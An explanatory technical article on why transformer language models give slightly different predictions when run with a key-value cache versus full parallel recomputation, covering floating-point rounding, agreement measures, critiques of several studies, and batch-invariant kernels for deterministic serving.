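# Whether a language model gives the same predictions when run in parallel and token by token

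## Two ways to run the same model, and how to measure whether they agree

A language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) from the tokens before it. Most current language models are transformers, a neural-network design that can make its predictions in two ways. During training, it processes a whole text at once and predicts every token in parallel. When it writes a reply, it processes the text one token at a time. The two procedures are usually the same function mathematically, but their outputs tend to differ slightly in practice. For some designs, the outputs differ because the parallel procedure computes a different function.

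Whether the two methods agree matters whenever someone runs a model one way to learn how it behaves the other way. Developers, for example, train models in parallel but deploy them token by token. An auditor who suspects a company of secretly serving a cheaper model can recompute a logged answer in parallel, but then has to decide whether a small discrepancy comes from rounding or from a substituted model.

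### Next-token prediction, prefill and decode

At each position in a text, the network ends its work by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, put the usual size of a vocabulary at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σᵤ exp(z(u))

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. To produce text, a program either samples a token from these probabilities or always takes the token with the highest logit (greedy decoding). It then appends the token to the text and runs the model again to predict the next one.

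Training doesn't need this loop, because the text already exists. The network receives all of it and learns to give each token a high probability based on the actual tokens before it. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) describes this practice, called teacher forcing, as the implicit standard for transformers. It works only if each prediction depends solely on earlier tokens. A prediction for the tenth token is useless if the tenth token was used to compute it.

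The leak could happen in just one place, the attention layers, where positions exchange information. Each attention layer computes three vectors for every position: a query, a key and a value. At position t it compares the query with the keys, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and returns a weighted sum of the values:

output(t) = Σᵢ w(t,i) · value(i), where w(t,i) = exp(s(t,i)) / Σⱼ exp(s(t,j)) and s(t,i) = query(t) · key(i) / √d

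Here d is the length of the vectors. The causal mask sets s(t,i) to minus infinity whenever position i comes after position t (Xiao and Zhu, 2026, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens get zero weight.

Prefill processes all tokens of a given text in one parallel pass. Chat systems prefill the user's prompt before they start to answer. Decode processes or generates text one token at a time. If nothing were stored between steps, the network would have to run through the first 1,000 tokens again to write the 1,001st. Serving programs avoid this with a key-value cache, which holds the keys and values of all earlier tokens in every layer. Each step computes a query, a key and a value for the new token only, appends the key and value to the cache, and attends over the cached keys and values. Writing 1,000 tokens then takes 1,000 single-token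 passes. Without the cache, the network would process 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 token positions.

Xiao and Zhu note that arithmetic speed limits prefill, while memory traffic limits decode because every step has to read the cache again. Engineers therefore write different programs for the two modes, and the disagreements between their predictions start with the differences between those programs.

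### Why the order makes no difference in exact arithmetic

The cache holds keys and values that the network computed when the text was shorter, and the network does not update them as the text grows. The argument that this is harmless is by induction over the layers.

Before the first layer, the vector at position t depends only on the token there and on the number t, so prefill and decode start from identical vectors. Suppose the vectors going into some layer agree at every position. The layer computes queries, keys and values from each position's vector separately, so these agree too. At position t, decode sums over positions 1 to t, which is all that the cache holds. Prefill sums over the entire text, but the mask gives everything after t zero weight, so the result is the same. The rest of the layer also works on each position separately, so the layer's outputs agree. The same argument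 applies to each following layer, so the final logits are equal.

The proof depends on the causal mask. Without it, adding token 11 would change the vector at position 10, and the cached key for position 10 would be out of date. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) uses the proof-checking language Lean to prove a more general result, which holds for any layer whose output at a position depends only on that position and earlier ones. This includes recurrent models, which carry forward a fixed-size state instead of a growing cache. *Knowledge Packs* (Pustovit, 2026) gives a shorter proof and states two conditions explicitly. The encoding of a token's position must depend only on its index, and the choice of each next token must be deterministic if the generated texts are to match.

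A weaker claim is that the cache only stores keys and values that can be recomputed from the vectors entering each layer. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) tests this by recording those vectors, recomputing the keys and values, and comparing them with the cache. They matched bit for bit in every full-attention model tested. But the recorded vectors and the cache came from the same pass, so the test doesn't show whether a different pass, with the tokens grouped differently, would have produced the same vectors.

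### Rounding

Often it wouldn't, because computers store a number as a fixed count of significant digits and an exponent, and they round after each operation. The table gives the three formats that matter most here. The digit counts and rounding errors are from *Half Precision Arithmetic* (Higham, 2018), and the gaps in the last column follow from the digit counts.

| Format | Significant binary digits | Largest relative rounding error | Gap between neighbouring numbers from 16 to 32 |
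|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 0.0039 | 0.125 |
| fp16 | 11 | 0.00049 | 0.016 |
| fp32 | 24 | 0.00000006 | 0.0000019 |

The most precise of the three, fp32, takes twice the memory of either of the other two. bf16 has about three decimal digits of precision (Higham, *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?*, 2020), so three-digit decimal arithmetic is a reasonable model of it. For example, the exact value of 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 is 1.008. Going from left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 is 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If the small numbers are added first, their sum is 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

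(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00

1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01

Both answers follow the rounding rules correctly. They differ because rounded addition isn't associative. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a more extreme example. Its program adds eight numbers, four and their negatives, in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different answers, although the true sum is zero.

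A transformer is largely made of sums, and the attention sum grows with the text. Prefill and decode often group its terms differently. Thinking Machines describe a program that adds up keys in blocks of 32. If 128 tokens arrive together, it uses four blocks. If 80 of them are already in the cache and the program handles cached and new tokens separately, the 80 need three blocks and the remaining 48 need two. That makes five blocks, and so a different reduction order, for the same 128 terms. (A system whose results don't depend on how it slices the text, or on what else it is processing, has what the post calls batch invariance.)

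Hardware reduces the problem somewhat. Many chips multiply bf16 numbers but keep the running sum in fp32, so adding in a different order changes only the last digits. Rounding the sum back to bf16 for storage usually removes the difference. Occasionally the sum lies right at a rounding boundary, and a difference in the seventh decimal digit becomes a full step in the third, which then affects the later layers.

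So a proof that two methods are equivalent can be correct even when their measured outputs differ. *Shared Global KV with Layer-Specific Local History* (2026) proves that a shortened way of building its cache is exact, but notes that the proof applies to arithmetic on real numbers and that different matrix shapes can change the rounding. It concludes that one still has to check the cache by running it.

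### Telling rounding from a real difference

A numerical mismatch comes only from rounding, so it would disappear in exact arithmetic. A structural mismatch would remain, because the two computations are different functions. Better arithmetic can fix a numerical mismatch, but fixing a structural one requires changing the model or the algorithm.

*Power law graph attention* (2026) describes a design in which the attention scores pass through an operator that the network computes from its input. Caching that operator can save work during decoding, but a longer text is a different input, so full recomputation might produce a different operator. The paper proves that the cached and full computations are the same function if the operator never varies with the input. If it does vary, they aren't guaranteed to match. Implementation errors can also cause structural mismatches. Pustovit built two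 caches separately and joined them, so both began at position 0 and the second text had never attended to the first. Accuracy on 200 questions fell from 84.0% to 78.0%. When he computed the second cache with the first as context, accuracy was 84.5%.

Repeating the comparison in fp32 can show whether a mismatch comes from rounding or is structural. Rounding error in fp32 is 65,536 times smaller than in bf16, so a difference due to rounding should nearly disappear, while a structural one should stay about the same size. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) used this test on transformers with the cache on and off. In fp32, the difference in stored keys and values between the two runs dropped to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is the size of fp32 rounding error.

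Both runs must start from the same stored weights. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model, TinyLlama, in bf16 and fp16. With everything in fp32, all of its outputs matched. When the weights were stored in the two short formats and only the computing was done in fp32, 88% matched on a set of mathematics problems, because storage had already rounded the weights to different values. Some Nvidia chips also have a mode called TensorFloat-32, which has the range of fp32 but only the precision of fp16, so a test that runs in that mode by accident proves little. It's better to compare logits than generated text, since two texts can match while the logits behind them are far apart. Even when the logits agree, the result covers only the inputs tested.

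### Measures of agreement

Suppose two computations process the same text x₁ … x_N. At position t, they produce logits zₜ and z′ₜ, which give the probabilities pₜ and qₜ for the token at that position, given all earlier tokens. If the computations generate their own text instead, yₜ and y′ₜ are the tokens they generate at position t.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Bitwise equality | zₜ(v) and z′ₜ(v) are identical in every stored digit, for all t and v |
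| Log-probability difference | δₜ = log qₜ(xₜ) − log pₜ(xₜ) |
| KL divergence | KL(pₜ‖qₜ) = Σᵥ pₜ(v) · log(pₜ(v) / qₜ(v)) |
| Total-variation distance | TV(pₜ, qₜ) = ½ Σᵥ abs(pₜ(v) − qₜ(v)) |
| Top-1 agreement | share of positions t at which pₜ and qₜ rank the same token first |
| Perplexity change | PPL(q) / PPL(p), where PPL(p) = exp(−(1/N) Σₜ log pₜ(xₜ)) |
| Position of first difference | t* = the smallest t for which yₜ ≠ y′ₜ |

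Bitwise equality is the strictest measure, because one changed bit in one logit counts as failure. The log-probability difference covers only the token that appears in the text, while KL divergence and total-variation distance cover the whole distribution. Total-variation distance is the probability that two samplers draw different tokens when they share random numbers in the way that makes their draws match most often.

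These measures can give sharply conflicting results. Suppose one computation gives three tokens the probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and the other gives them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.01. The top token changes, although the total-variation distance is only 0.01 and the KL divergence about 0.0002. If the probabilities are instead 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 in one computation and 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 in the other, the top token stays the same, but the distance is 0.30 and the divergence 0.23, which is a large difference for anyone who samples.

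Perplexity is the least sensitive measure. The ratio in the table equals exp(−δ̄), where δ̄ is the average signed difference in log-probability. If half the tokens become more likely and the other half less likely by the same factor, perplexity doesn't change. An unchanged perplexity is therefore weak evidence that two computations agree token by token.

The measures also belong to two kinds of experiment. In a teacher-forced comparison, both computations read the same fixed text. A disagreement at token 40 does not change what they read at token 41, so each position tests the arithmetic separately. In a free-running comparison, each computation reads its own output. After the first difference, they are reading different texts and may continue to write different sentences even if the arithmetic never disagrees again. A single extra word can also shift the position of every later token, so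 that the two outputs no longer line up.

This is why a count of matching positions is not very informative in a free-running test. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), which compares the software packages that run models, instead reports the position of the first mismatch. Du and colleagues also report how many whole outputs are identical. When TinyLlama answered 100 mathematics problems in both bf16 and fp16, with up to 256 tokens per answer, 41 of the 100 pairs of answers were identical. In the other 59 pairs, the answers differed in length by 34 tokens on average and by 236 at most. Identical text is a strict standard, though, and more pairs (58 of the 100) reached the same final number.

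### When the top token flips

A small change in the logits affects greedy decoding only if it changes which token comes first. Du and colleagues state exactly when that happens. Let a be the original top token and Δz(v) the change in the logit of token v. Then a loses its place if and only if some other token v satisfies

Δz(v) − Δz(a) > z(a) − z(v)

This follows from rearranging the condition for v to beat a, z(v) + Δz(v) > z(a) + Δz(a), into Δz(v) − Δz(a) > z(a) − z(v). Exact ties need a separate rule. When v is the runner-up, the right-hand side is the margin, the difference between the two highest logits. Suppose these are 10.00 and 9.90. The second then has to gain more than 0.10 on the first to overtake it. If both rise by 0.50, the order stays the same. If the first falls by 0.03 and the second rises by 0.03, the gap shrinks to 0.04 and the order still holds.

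A cruder test can guarantee that the prediction won't change. If no logit moves by more than τ, no difference between two logits moves by more than 2τ, so a margin above 2τ can't be reversed. Mohsenvand uses this to certify a small arithmetic model on a fixed list of 2,446 inputs. The smallest margin on the list was 3.02. When he processed the inputs in groups, which alters the rounding, no logit moved by more than 1.09, so no margin could move by more than 2.18. This bound was loose, and no margin actually moved by more than 0.64, because errors in different logits are partly shared and the shared part cancels when one logit is subtracted from another.

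On ordinary text, outputs can split even though the changes in the logits are small. The typical change in the TinyLlama experiment was only about 0.026. Du and colleagues found that the error that had built up in the network's layers was about the same whether or not the outputs split. The margin, however, averaged 0.039 at the point where outputs split and 5.73 in the outputs that stayed together. In 30 of the 59 splits, the top two logits were exactly tied in bf16. Such ties can happen easily because bf16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, as the table of formats shows, so two logits that differ by less can round to the same value.

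### From one token to a whole answer

Rare disagreements add up over a long output. Suppose that two computations agree on the top token 99.2% of the time in a teacher-forced test, and that disagreements occur independently. The chance that n greedy tokens all match is then 0.992ⁿ, which is about 45% for 100 tokens and 2% for 500. Half of all outputs would have diverged by token 87. To keep 95% of 500-token outputs identical, the two computations would have to agree on 99.99% of tokens.

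But flips aren't independent, because they happen where margins are small, and margins depend on the text. A sentence with several equally good continuations has many small margins, while a line of boilerplate code may have none. Suppose half of all prompts never produce a flip and the other half have 98.4% agreement per token. The average is again 99.2%, but 60% of outputs still match after 100 tokens and 50% after 500, where the simple formula gave 45% and 2%. Variation of this kind between prompts always makes the true figure higher than the formula's, because the average of aⁿ is never less than the nth power of the average of a.

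The TinyLlama results look uneven in this way. If 41% of the output pairs still match after 256 tokens, and the chance of a split is the same at every token, agreement per token is about 99.65%. At that rate, 16 of the 100 pairs would be expected to split within the first 51 tokens and 29 after the first 101. Du and colleagues counted 33 and 11. Some answers ended before the 256-token limit, which would also reduce the number of late splits, so differences between prompts don't account for the whole gap.

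Rounding errors in the cache can also build up, which would have the opposite effect, making later tokens more likely to differ than earlier ones. The kind of text matters too. The share of identical outputs was 10 to 15 percentage points lower for models trained to reason at length than for instruction-tuned models of the same size, and close calls were 1.7 times as frequent. A per-token agreement rate measured on encyclopedia articles may therefore be a poor guide to how long two runs of a mathematical argument will keep producing the same tokens.

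## A transformer run with and without its cache

The simplest way to compare prefill with decode is to have a model answer the same question twice, once with its key-value cache and once prefilling the whole text again for every new token. Chodavarapu and Xu made this comparison 31,500 times in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, and the two answers differed every time. Judging by the study's numbers, something other than rounding probably caused most of these differences, though rounding can cause them too.

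### 31,500 pairs of answers

Chodavarapu and Xu ran three open models, LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-2B, in fp16 on one Nvidia H100 chip. Each model answered 700 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset with and without its cache, using greedy decoding and two kinds of random sampling, under five random seeds. The cached and uncached runs shared a seed at every step so that the random draws couldn't cause a difference on their own. Answers could be up to 128 tokens long. No cached run matched its uncached counterpart, even under greedy decoding, and the mean KL divergence between their predictions was between 10.7 and 12.8.

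They explain that rounding gives the two runs slightly different keys and values. The cached run stores its keys and values and reads them again at every later step, so a single error affects all the text generated afterwards. They estimate that a single dot product, the multiply-and-add operation used to compute each attention score, has a relative error of about 0.036%, regardless of the text's length.

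They also think some attention designs make this worse. An attention layer has many query heads, which compare queries with keys in parallel. In LLaMA-2, each query head has its own keys and values. Mistral and Gemma use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values (four heads in Mistral, two in Gemma). An error in a shared key affects every head that uses it, so the heads' errors are correlated and can't cancel as independent errors might.

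Chodavarapu and Xu used activation patching to look for the source of the difference. They copied internal vectors from the cached run into the uncached run, first one layer at a time and then in all layers together. If the difference were in those vectors, copying them should have moved the uncached predictions towards the cached ones. The median effect of copying a single layer was almost exactly zero, and copying all layers increased the divergence by 2.6% to 5.3% on average. From this they conclude that the error must be in the cache.

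### The same comparison, a hundred times smaller

They then reran 600 problems per model in both fp16 and fp32, for 32 tokens each.

| Model | KL, main experiment (fp16, greedy) | KL, rerun in fp16 | Flips, rerun in fp16 | KL, rerun in fp32 | Flips, rerun in fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 10.68 | 0.113 | 1.15% | 2.80 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.46 | 0.122 | 1.14% | 2.50 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
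| Gemma-2-2B | 12.66 | 0.112 | 1.03% | 2.78 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

(One passage of the paper describes the fp32 figure as a difference in the stored keys and values, but the results give it as a KL divergence between predictions.)

The difference vanishes in the fp32 columns, where the arithmetic is more precise, but this result is less clean than it looks. The fp16 rerun used the same models, number format and benchmark as the main experiment, yet its divergence was about a hundred times smaller. Shorter answers can't explain the drop, because the divergence in the main experiment stayed high through all 128 steps.

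The flip rates don't fit the main experiment's results either. They must be shares of token positions, since no whole number of problems out of 600 comes to 1.15%. If 1.15% of tokens flipped independently, about 23% of 128-token answers would contain no flip, and the share would be higher if flips clustered in certain answers. In the main experiment, all 31,500 answers contained at least one flip.

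The fp32 test therefore explains only the small effect. Switching to fp32 reduced the divergence from 0.11 to almost nothing, but the divergences of 11 and 0.11 were both measured in the same format. Chodavarapu and Xu report a reduction of more than eight orders of magnitude, which compares the fp32 rerun with the main experiment. Within the rerun, the divergence fell by a factor of four to five million.

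A divergence above 10 is also implausibly large for rounding error. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If the uncached run had given every token the same probability, its divergence from the cached run could not have exceeded ln 32,000, or about 10.4. The reported divergence is 10.7, so the uncached predictions matched the cached ones less well, on average, than a uniform distribution would have. For comparison, Du and colleagues found a typical logit gap of 0.026 between bf16 and fp16. Random errors of that size would give a divergence of roughly 0.0003 (half the square of the error).

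### The first token and the first layer

Chodavarapu and Xu report that prefill produced identical internal vectors in both runs, in every layer. The first generated token depends only on those vectors, so it should also be identical. Yet the median position of the first flip was 0 for all three models, which they interpret as most answers diverging at the first generated token. They may be counting from the token after that one. But at least half of the pairs would still have diverged at the first token where they could, even though the rerun had about one flip per hundred tokens.

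The internal vectors raise a similar problem. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. After one decode step, the similarity between the cached and uncached vectors at the first layer was 0.49 for LLaMA-2 and 0.015 for Mistral. A relative error of 0.036% would leave it at about 0.9999999. For two vectors of equal length to have a similarity of 0.49, the difference between them must be about as large as the vectors themselves, which is some 2,800 times the stated rounding error. The error also can't have built up over many layers, since these vectors come from the first.

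The evidence that sharing heads amplifies rounding errors is mixed at best. Mistral, which shares heads, did end up with vectors further apart after the next layer than LLaMA-2, which doesn't (a distance of 902 against 362), but the distance had grown 35-fold in Mistral and 105-fold in LLaMA-2. Gemma, which also shares heads, had the smallest distances and the largest KL divergence. In the fp16 rerun the three models differed little. It's quite possible that sharing has this effect, but it can't be established by comparing three models that differ in size, training and attention design.

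The patching result doesn't locate the error either. An uncached run discards its internal vectors after each step and recomputes them from the text. A vector copied in at one step can therefore affect later steps only by changing the token chosen at that step, so the effect on the average divergence would be small wherever the difference came from. The cache also has no independent source of error, because the network computes keys and values from those same internal vectors. When *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* transferred the vectors from one prompt's run to another's, the second run gave exactly the first run's predictions, whichever layer received them. Chodavarapu and Xu acknowledge that they argue by elimination and that the missing experiment is to swap the cached keys and values directly.

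### What else could explain the result

Two explanations would fit the numbers better, though both are conjecture. The first is that most of the divergence comes from comparing predictions after the two texts have begun to differ, when the predictions have little to do with each other. Suppose the divergence is about 10 at those positions and near zero elsewhere. With 1.15% of positions affected, the average would be about 0.115, close to the rerun's 0.113 for LLaMA-2. With nearly all positions affected, it would be about 10, as in the main experiment. This would also explain why pairs that began to differ earlier had a higher average divergence, which the study attributes to the model's uncertainty. Those pairs had more steps at which the texts differed.

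That does not explain why the texts diverged almost at once in one experiment and hardly ever in the other. The second conjecture is that the two generation loops in the main experiment differed in more than the order of their sums. Chodavarapu and Xu wrote their own loops to record the full predictions at every step. If a loop gave the uncached model only the newest token, for example, without the preceding text, it would produce identical vectors during prefill, immediate flips, nearly unrelated vectors afterwards and poor answers. Finding out whether something like this happened would require checking their code.

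A faulty uncached loop might also explain why the cached runs scored higher in eight of nine conditions, since there is no obvious reason why rounding should favour correct answers. The study treats this pattern as evidence of a systematic bias, but accuracy was between 1.1% and 6.6% in every condition, partly because the 128-token limit cut some answers short. Repeating the greedy runs with different seeds adds no evidence, because every repetition gives the same answer. Under greedy decoding, LLaMA-2 scored 3.3% with the cache and 2.0% without it, a difference of about nine problems out of 700, each counted five times.

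Rounding in fp16 can change the text a model writes, and in the rerun, using fp32 removed every flip across 57,600 token positions. The study doesn't establish that caching has a large, systematic effect or that it makes answers better.

### How such comparisons go wrong

It is easy to make mistakes when comparing the two modes. A user on the forum of Hugging Face, which makes the Transformers software library, compared the logits GPT-2 produced while generating text with those from one pass over the finished text. In *Logits from generate and model call different*, the user reports differences of up to 72.8. The comparison was off by one position, because the second row of one printed list matches the first row of the other to within about 0.0001.

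In another thread, *Outputs change if re-using KVCache (past_key_values) for model.forward and generation*, a user cached the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." and then asked for the capital of France, with no space between the two sentences. Without the stored cache, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered Paris. With it, the model also answered Paris but added that the question was incomplete. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, given the same input, repeated the question without its first word. A reply in the thread attributes the difference to 16-bit precision. A likelier cause, though this is again a conjecture, is that the tokenizer merged the full stop and "What" into a single token. The cache already held a token for the full stop in that position, so the program would have skipped the merged token as already processed, losing "What".

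Some structural mismatches come from bugs in the library itself. edmond, in *use_cache=False changes behavior*, reported that a model gave proper output with the cache off and that a fix was under way. The title of a proposed code change from April 2026, *Fix Gemma4 use_cache=False producing bad logits*, describes the opposite fault. A structural mismatch also occurred when *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* ran Gemma 3 through its own cache-free procedure. Accuracy on a test of common-sense sentence completion fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about what guessing would give, because most of Gemma 3's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens and the procedure bypassed that window.

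### Reusing a stored prefix

A cache can also be reused after an answer is finished. If many people ask about the same document, a provider can compute its keys and values once and load them for each new question. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (Zhang, 2026) proposes selling such caches. On a laptop, prefilling a document of 3,774 tokens took 14.7 seconds, while a single step with the cache already in memory took 0.3 seconds.

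Zhang argues that this reuse is exact, since the causal mask keeps the question from affecting the document's keys and values, and saving and loading doesn't change them. The question's tokens need position numbers that continue from the end of the document and a mask that lets them attend to all of it. If the model and number format are also the same, these tokens attend to exactly the same keys and values as they would in one pass over the document and question together.

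The argument holds in exact arithmetic. For real computers, Zhang also requires the programs to be deterministic, but that isn't quite enough, because a deterministic program may still group its sums differently when the document arrives alone than when it arrives with a question. In Zhang's test of Qwen3-4B in fp16, all 24 greedy tokens matched, but the logits for the next token differed by up to 0.02. A shift of that size can change the top token only if its lead over the second is 0.04 or less. Storing the cache as 8-bit integers halved its size, but only 16 of 32 tokens then matched.

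*AnchorKV* (2026) separates the effect of storing a cache from the effect of dividing the computation. Its method rebuilds a cache from a smaller set of stored vectors. On 1,765 examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B produced bitwise identical logits from the rebuilt cache and the original. A control compared processing the text in one pass with processing it as a prefix and then a continuation. In bf16, this change alone shifted logits by up to 1.25, which is ten times the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers in the range from 16 to 32. So loading a faithful copy of a cache does not reduce accuracy, and the differences come from splitting the text into two passes.

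The differences can begin before the first attention sum. The forum user with the France question also counted how many first-layer keys changed when the model received a text in two parts instead of one. About 12% differed in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of these keys depends only on its token and position, so the likely source is the matrix multiplication that produces them, which software may carry out differently for 20 tokens than for 70. The count does not measure how large the differences were.

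### How often the text changes

In small tests, the text is often the same with and without the cache. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* generated 30 greedy tokens from each of six models, once with the cache and once with full recomputation, and all 180 tokens matched. This is hard to reconcile with the texts always diverging near the start, but it doesn't rule out occasional differences. At the 1.15% rate in Chodavarapu and Xu's rerun, all 180 tokens would match about one time in eight.

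The logits can differ even when the tokens match. *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (2026) compares two ways of building a bf16 cache for the same edited text, with three separately built caches for each. It notes that the logits can fail a bitwise equality test in every case while the top token changes far less often. In a third Hugging Face thread, *Model.generate use_cache=True generates different results than use_cache=False*, a user found that bf16 scores differed from the second generated token on. In fp32, the printed scores agreed to within about 0.0001.

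The best evidence on longer outputs is *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), which tested llama.cpp and vLLM, two programs for serving models. It compared runs in which the server kept the keys and values of the conversation so far with runs in which it recomputed them for each new request. Both arms used a cache while writing a reply. The models worked through 80 tasks that required calling software tools over several turns, with greedy decoding and one request at a time.

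With reuse off, two runs of the whole workload agreed on all 277,280 tokens and their log-probabilities, so nothing else in the set-up was causing variation. With reuse on, Qwen2.5-7B in 16-bit format diverged from the recomputed version in 37.4% of tasks. These tasks averaged about 313 generated tokens. If every token had the same chance of starting a divergence, that chance would be about 0.15%, and more than 80% of 128-token answers would be identical. Chodavarapu and Xu found no identical answers, though they used different models and software.

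Compressing the model's weights to about four bits raised the share of changed tasks to 82.5%. Near-ties between the top two tokens became only slightly more common. The effect of cache reuse on the margin between them changed more, growing 4.9-fold from the 16-bit to the three-bit version. When the researchers expanded the four-bit weights back to 16 bits and ran them through the 16-bit program, the share of changed tasks was not detectably different from the original 16-bit model's. Most of the increase therefore came from the arithmetic used for compressed weights, not from the compressed values themselves.

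The study also tested models that solved about nine in ten GSM8K problems. When the server reused the cache, some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy, as one would expect from rounding. This is a better test of whether caching helps than a comparison in which almost every answer is wrong.

Reuse also made repeated runs differ, because the server carried stored text over from earlier requests. By default, llama.cpp keeps a second store of whole conversations and picks the one that best matches a new request. With that store on, 31 of 80 tasks changed between two runs of the four-bit model. With it off, only the first task changed, which had started from an empty cache in the first run and from leftover text in the second.

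## One prompt sent a thousand times to the same server

A server can return different texts for the same prompt even under greedy decoding, depending on what else it is processing. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. Exact arithmetic would have given the same answer every time, but they got 80 different ones. The most common appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random had less than an 8% chance of being identical.

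All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight produced at most eight of the 80 different texts, so the other 992 must have later split into at least 72.

### Why parallel threads are mostly not to blame

A common explanation is that a graphics chip (GPU) adds numbers on many cores at once, the cores finish in an unpredictable order, and the order affects the rounding. This can happen when a program uses atomic adds, which let each core add its result to a shared total as soon as that result is ready.

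Thinking Machines rejects this explanation because the computation that turns a text into logits rarely uses atomic adds. It usually contains so many separate sums that each core can do whole sums by itself. If a program has to divide one sum among several cores, it can store the partial sums and then add them in a fixed order. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two bf16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and all the results were bitwise identical.

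In their account, what changes the reduction order is the size of the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. A GPU runs a separate program, or kernel, for each operation, and the fastest way to divide up the work depends on how much of it there is. They multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first row of a block of 2,048. The two results differed by as much as 1,669, although repeating either calculation gives the same result again. (The numbers ran from −1,000 to 1,000 and largely cancelled, so the gap is far bigger than it would be in a real model.)

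A server is therefore deterministic in the sense that the same set of requests would produce the same outputs. But a user controls only one of those requests. The batch size varies with the load on the server, so the user sees what looks like random variation. Thinking Machines point out that this would also happen on chips other than GPUs.

These kernels do not always give the same output for the same input. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on an Nvidia H100 with a single prompt in the batch. With the default attention kernel, from Nvidia's cuDNN library, three runs of ordinary greedy decoding gave three different texts. At step 280 of one comparison, a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, a single step in bf16, and this reversed the order of two competing tokens. When both that kernel and TensorFloat-32 were switched off, repeated runs were identical. The study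 doesn't establish what varied inside the kernel, so threads finishing in random order could still be the cause here.

The other requests in a batch can affect a prompt's output even when their number stays the same. Qi and colleagues ran each prompt ten times alongside different requests, whose lengths changed how much padding the server added to the prompt. Across 1,316 test conditions with batches of up to 16 requests, only 52.59% of pairs of outputs matched.

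### Normalisation and matrix multiplication

A transformer computes sums in three kinds of operation: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. Thinking Machines made all three batch-invariant by rewriting their kernels so that the order of addition doesn't depend on the batch.

Normalisation is the easiest operation to fix. It divides the vector at each position by the root mean square of its entries, which requires summing their squares. The simplest kernel gives each vector to one core, so the order of addition within each sum is always the same. With 200 or 2,000 vectors this keeps the chip busy, but with only a few, most cores would be idle. A fast kernel then divides each vector among several cores, which changes the order. Keeping one core per vector avoids this change but is slower for small batches. Thinking Machines argue that the lost speed matters little because a small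 batch finishes quickly anyway.

For matrix multiplication, a kernel divides the output into tiles, such as 128 by 128 numbers, and gives each tile to a core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 has only 64 tiles, too few to occupy a large GPU, so a fast kernel may also split the sums for each tile among several cores. For small batches, it may switch to different hardware instructions, which can add numbers in a different order. Thinking Machines compile one configuration and use it for every batch size. They report that this is about 20% slower than cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library.

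The slowdown can be much larger. In *CORUN*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured batch-invariant multiplications that took up to 36 times as long as standard ones. The slowdown grew with the length of the sums and shrank as the output got larger, as one would expect if it comes mainly from being unable to split a sum.

### Attention and the 1,000th token

Attention is harder because the number of terms grows with the text, and the server may process it in several pieces. When the model makes its prediction at the 1,000th token, the cache may hold all 999 earlier tokens, as in decode, none of them, as in prefill, or some of them, if the server prefills a long prompt in chunks or reuses a stored prefix. The kernel has to add the same 1,000 terms in the same order in every case.

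The earlier example, in which a kernel handles 80 cached and 48 new tokens separately, shows how this can go wrong.

| Situation | Blocks of keys |
|---|---|
| 128 new tokens | 1–32, 33–64, 65–96, 97–128 |
| 80 cached tokens, 48 new ones | 1–32, 33–64, 65–80, 81–112, 113–128 |

The 128th token attends to the same keys either way, but from key 65 onwards the kernel groups them differently. Writing the 48 new keys and values into the cache before attention starts fixes this, because the kernel then reads all 128 keys from one place and always forms the same four blocks.

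Decode creates another problem because the reduction order can depend on how busy the server is. In prefill, the kernel can give different positions in the text to different cores. In decode, each request has only one new position, so with a long cache and a small batch most cores would be idle. Fast kernels therefore split the keys among several cores and combine the partial results, which is called split-KV. They usually divide the keys evenly into as many pieces as are needed to fill the chip. With 1,000 keys and four pieces, each piece has 250 keys. On a busier server, two pieces of 500 might be enough, which would change the reduction order.

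Thinking Machines solves this by fixing the size of the pieces. If the size is 256, the 1,000th token's 1,000 keys form three pieces of 256 and one of 232. If the token is part of a 2,000-token prefill, the boundaries still fall after keys 256, 512 and 768. The fourth piece now runs to key 1,024, but the causal mask gives keys 1,001 to 1,024 zero weight, and adding zeros does not change a rounded sum. Fixing the number of pieces at four wouldn't work, because each piece of the 2,000-token prefill would have 500 keys, and the 1,000th token would draw on two pieces of 500 instead of four of 250.

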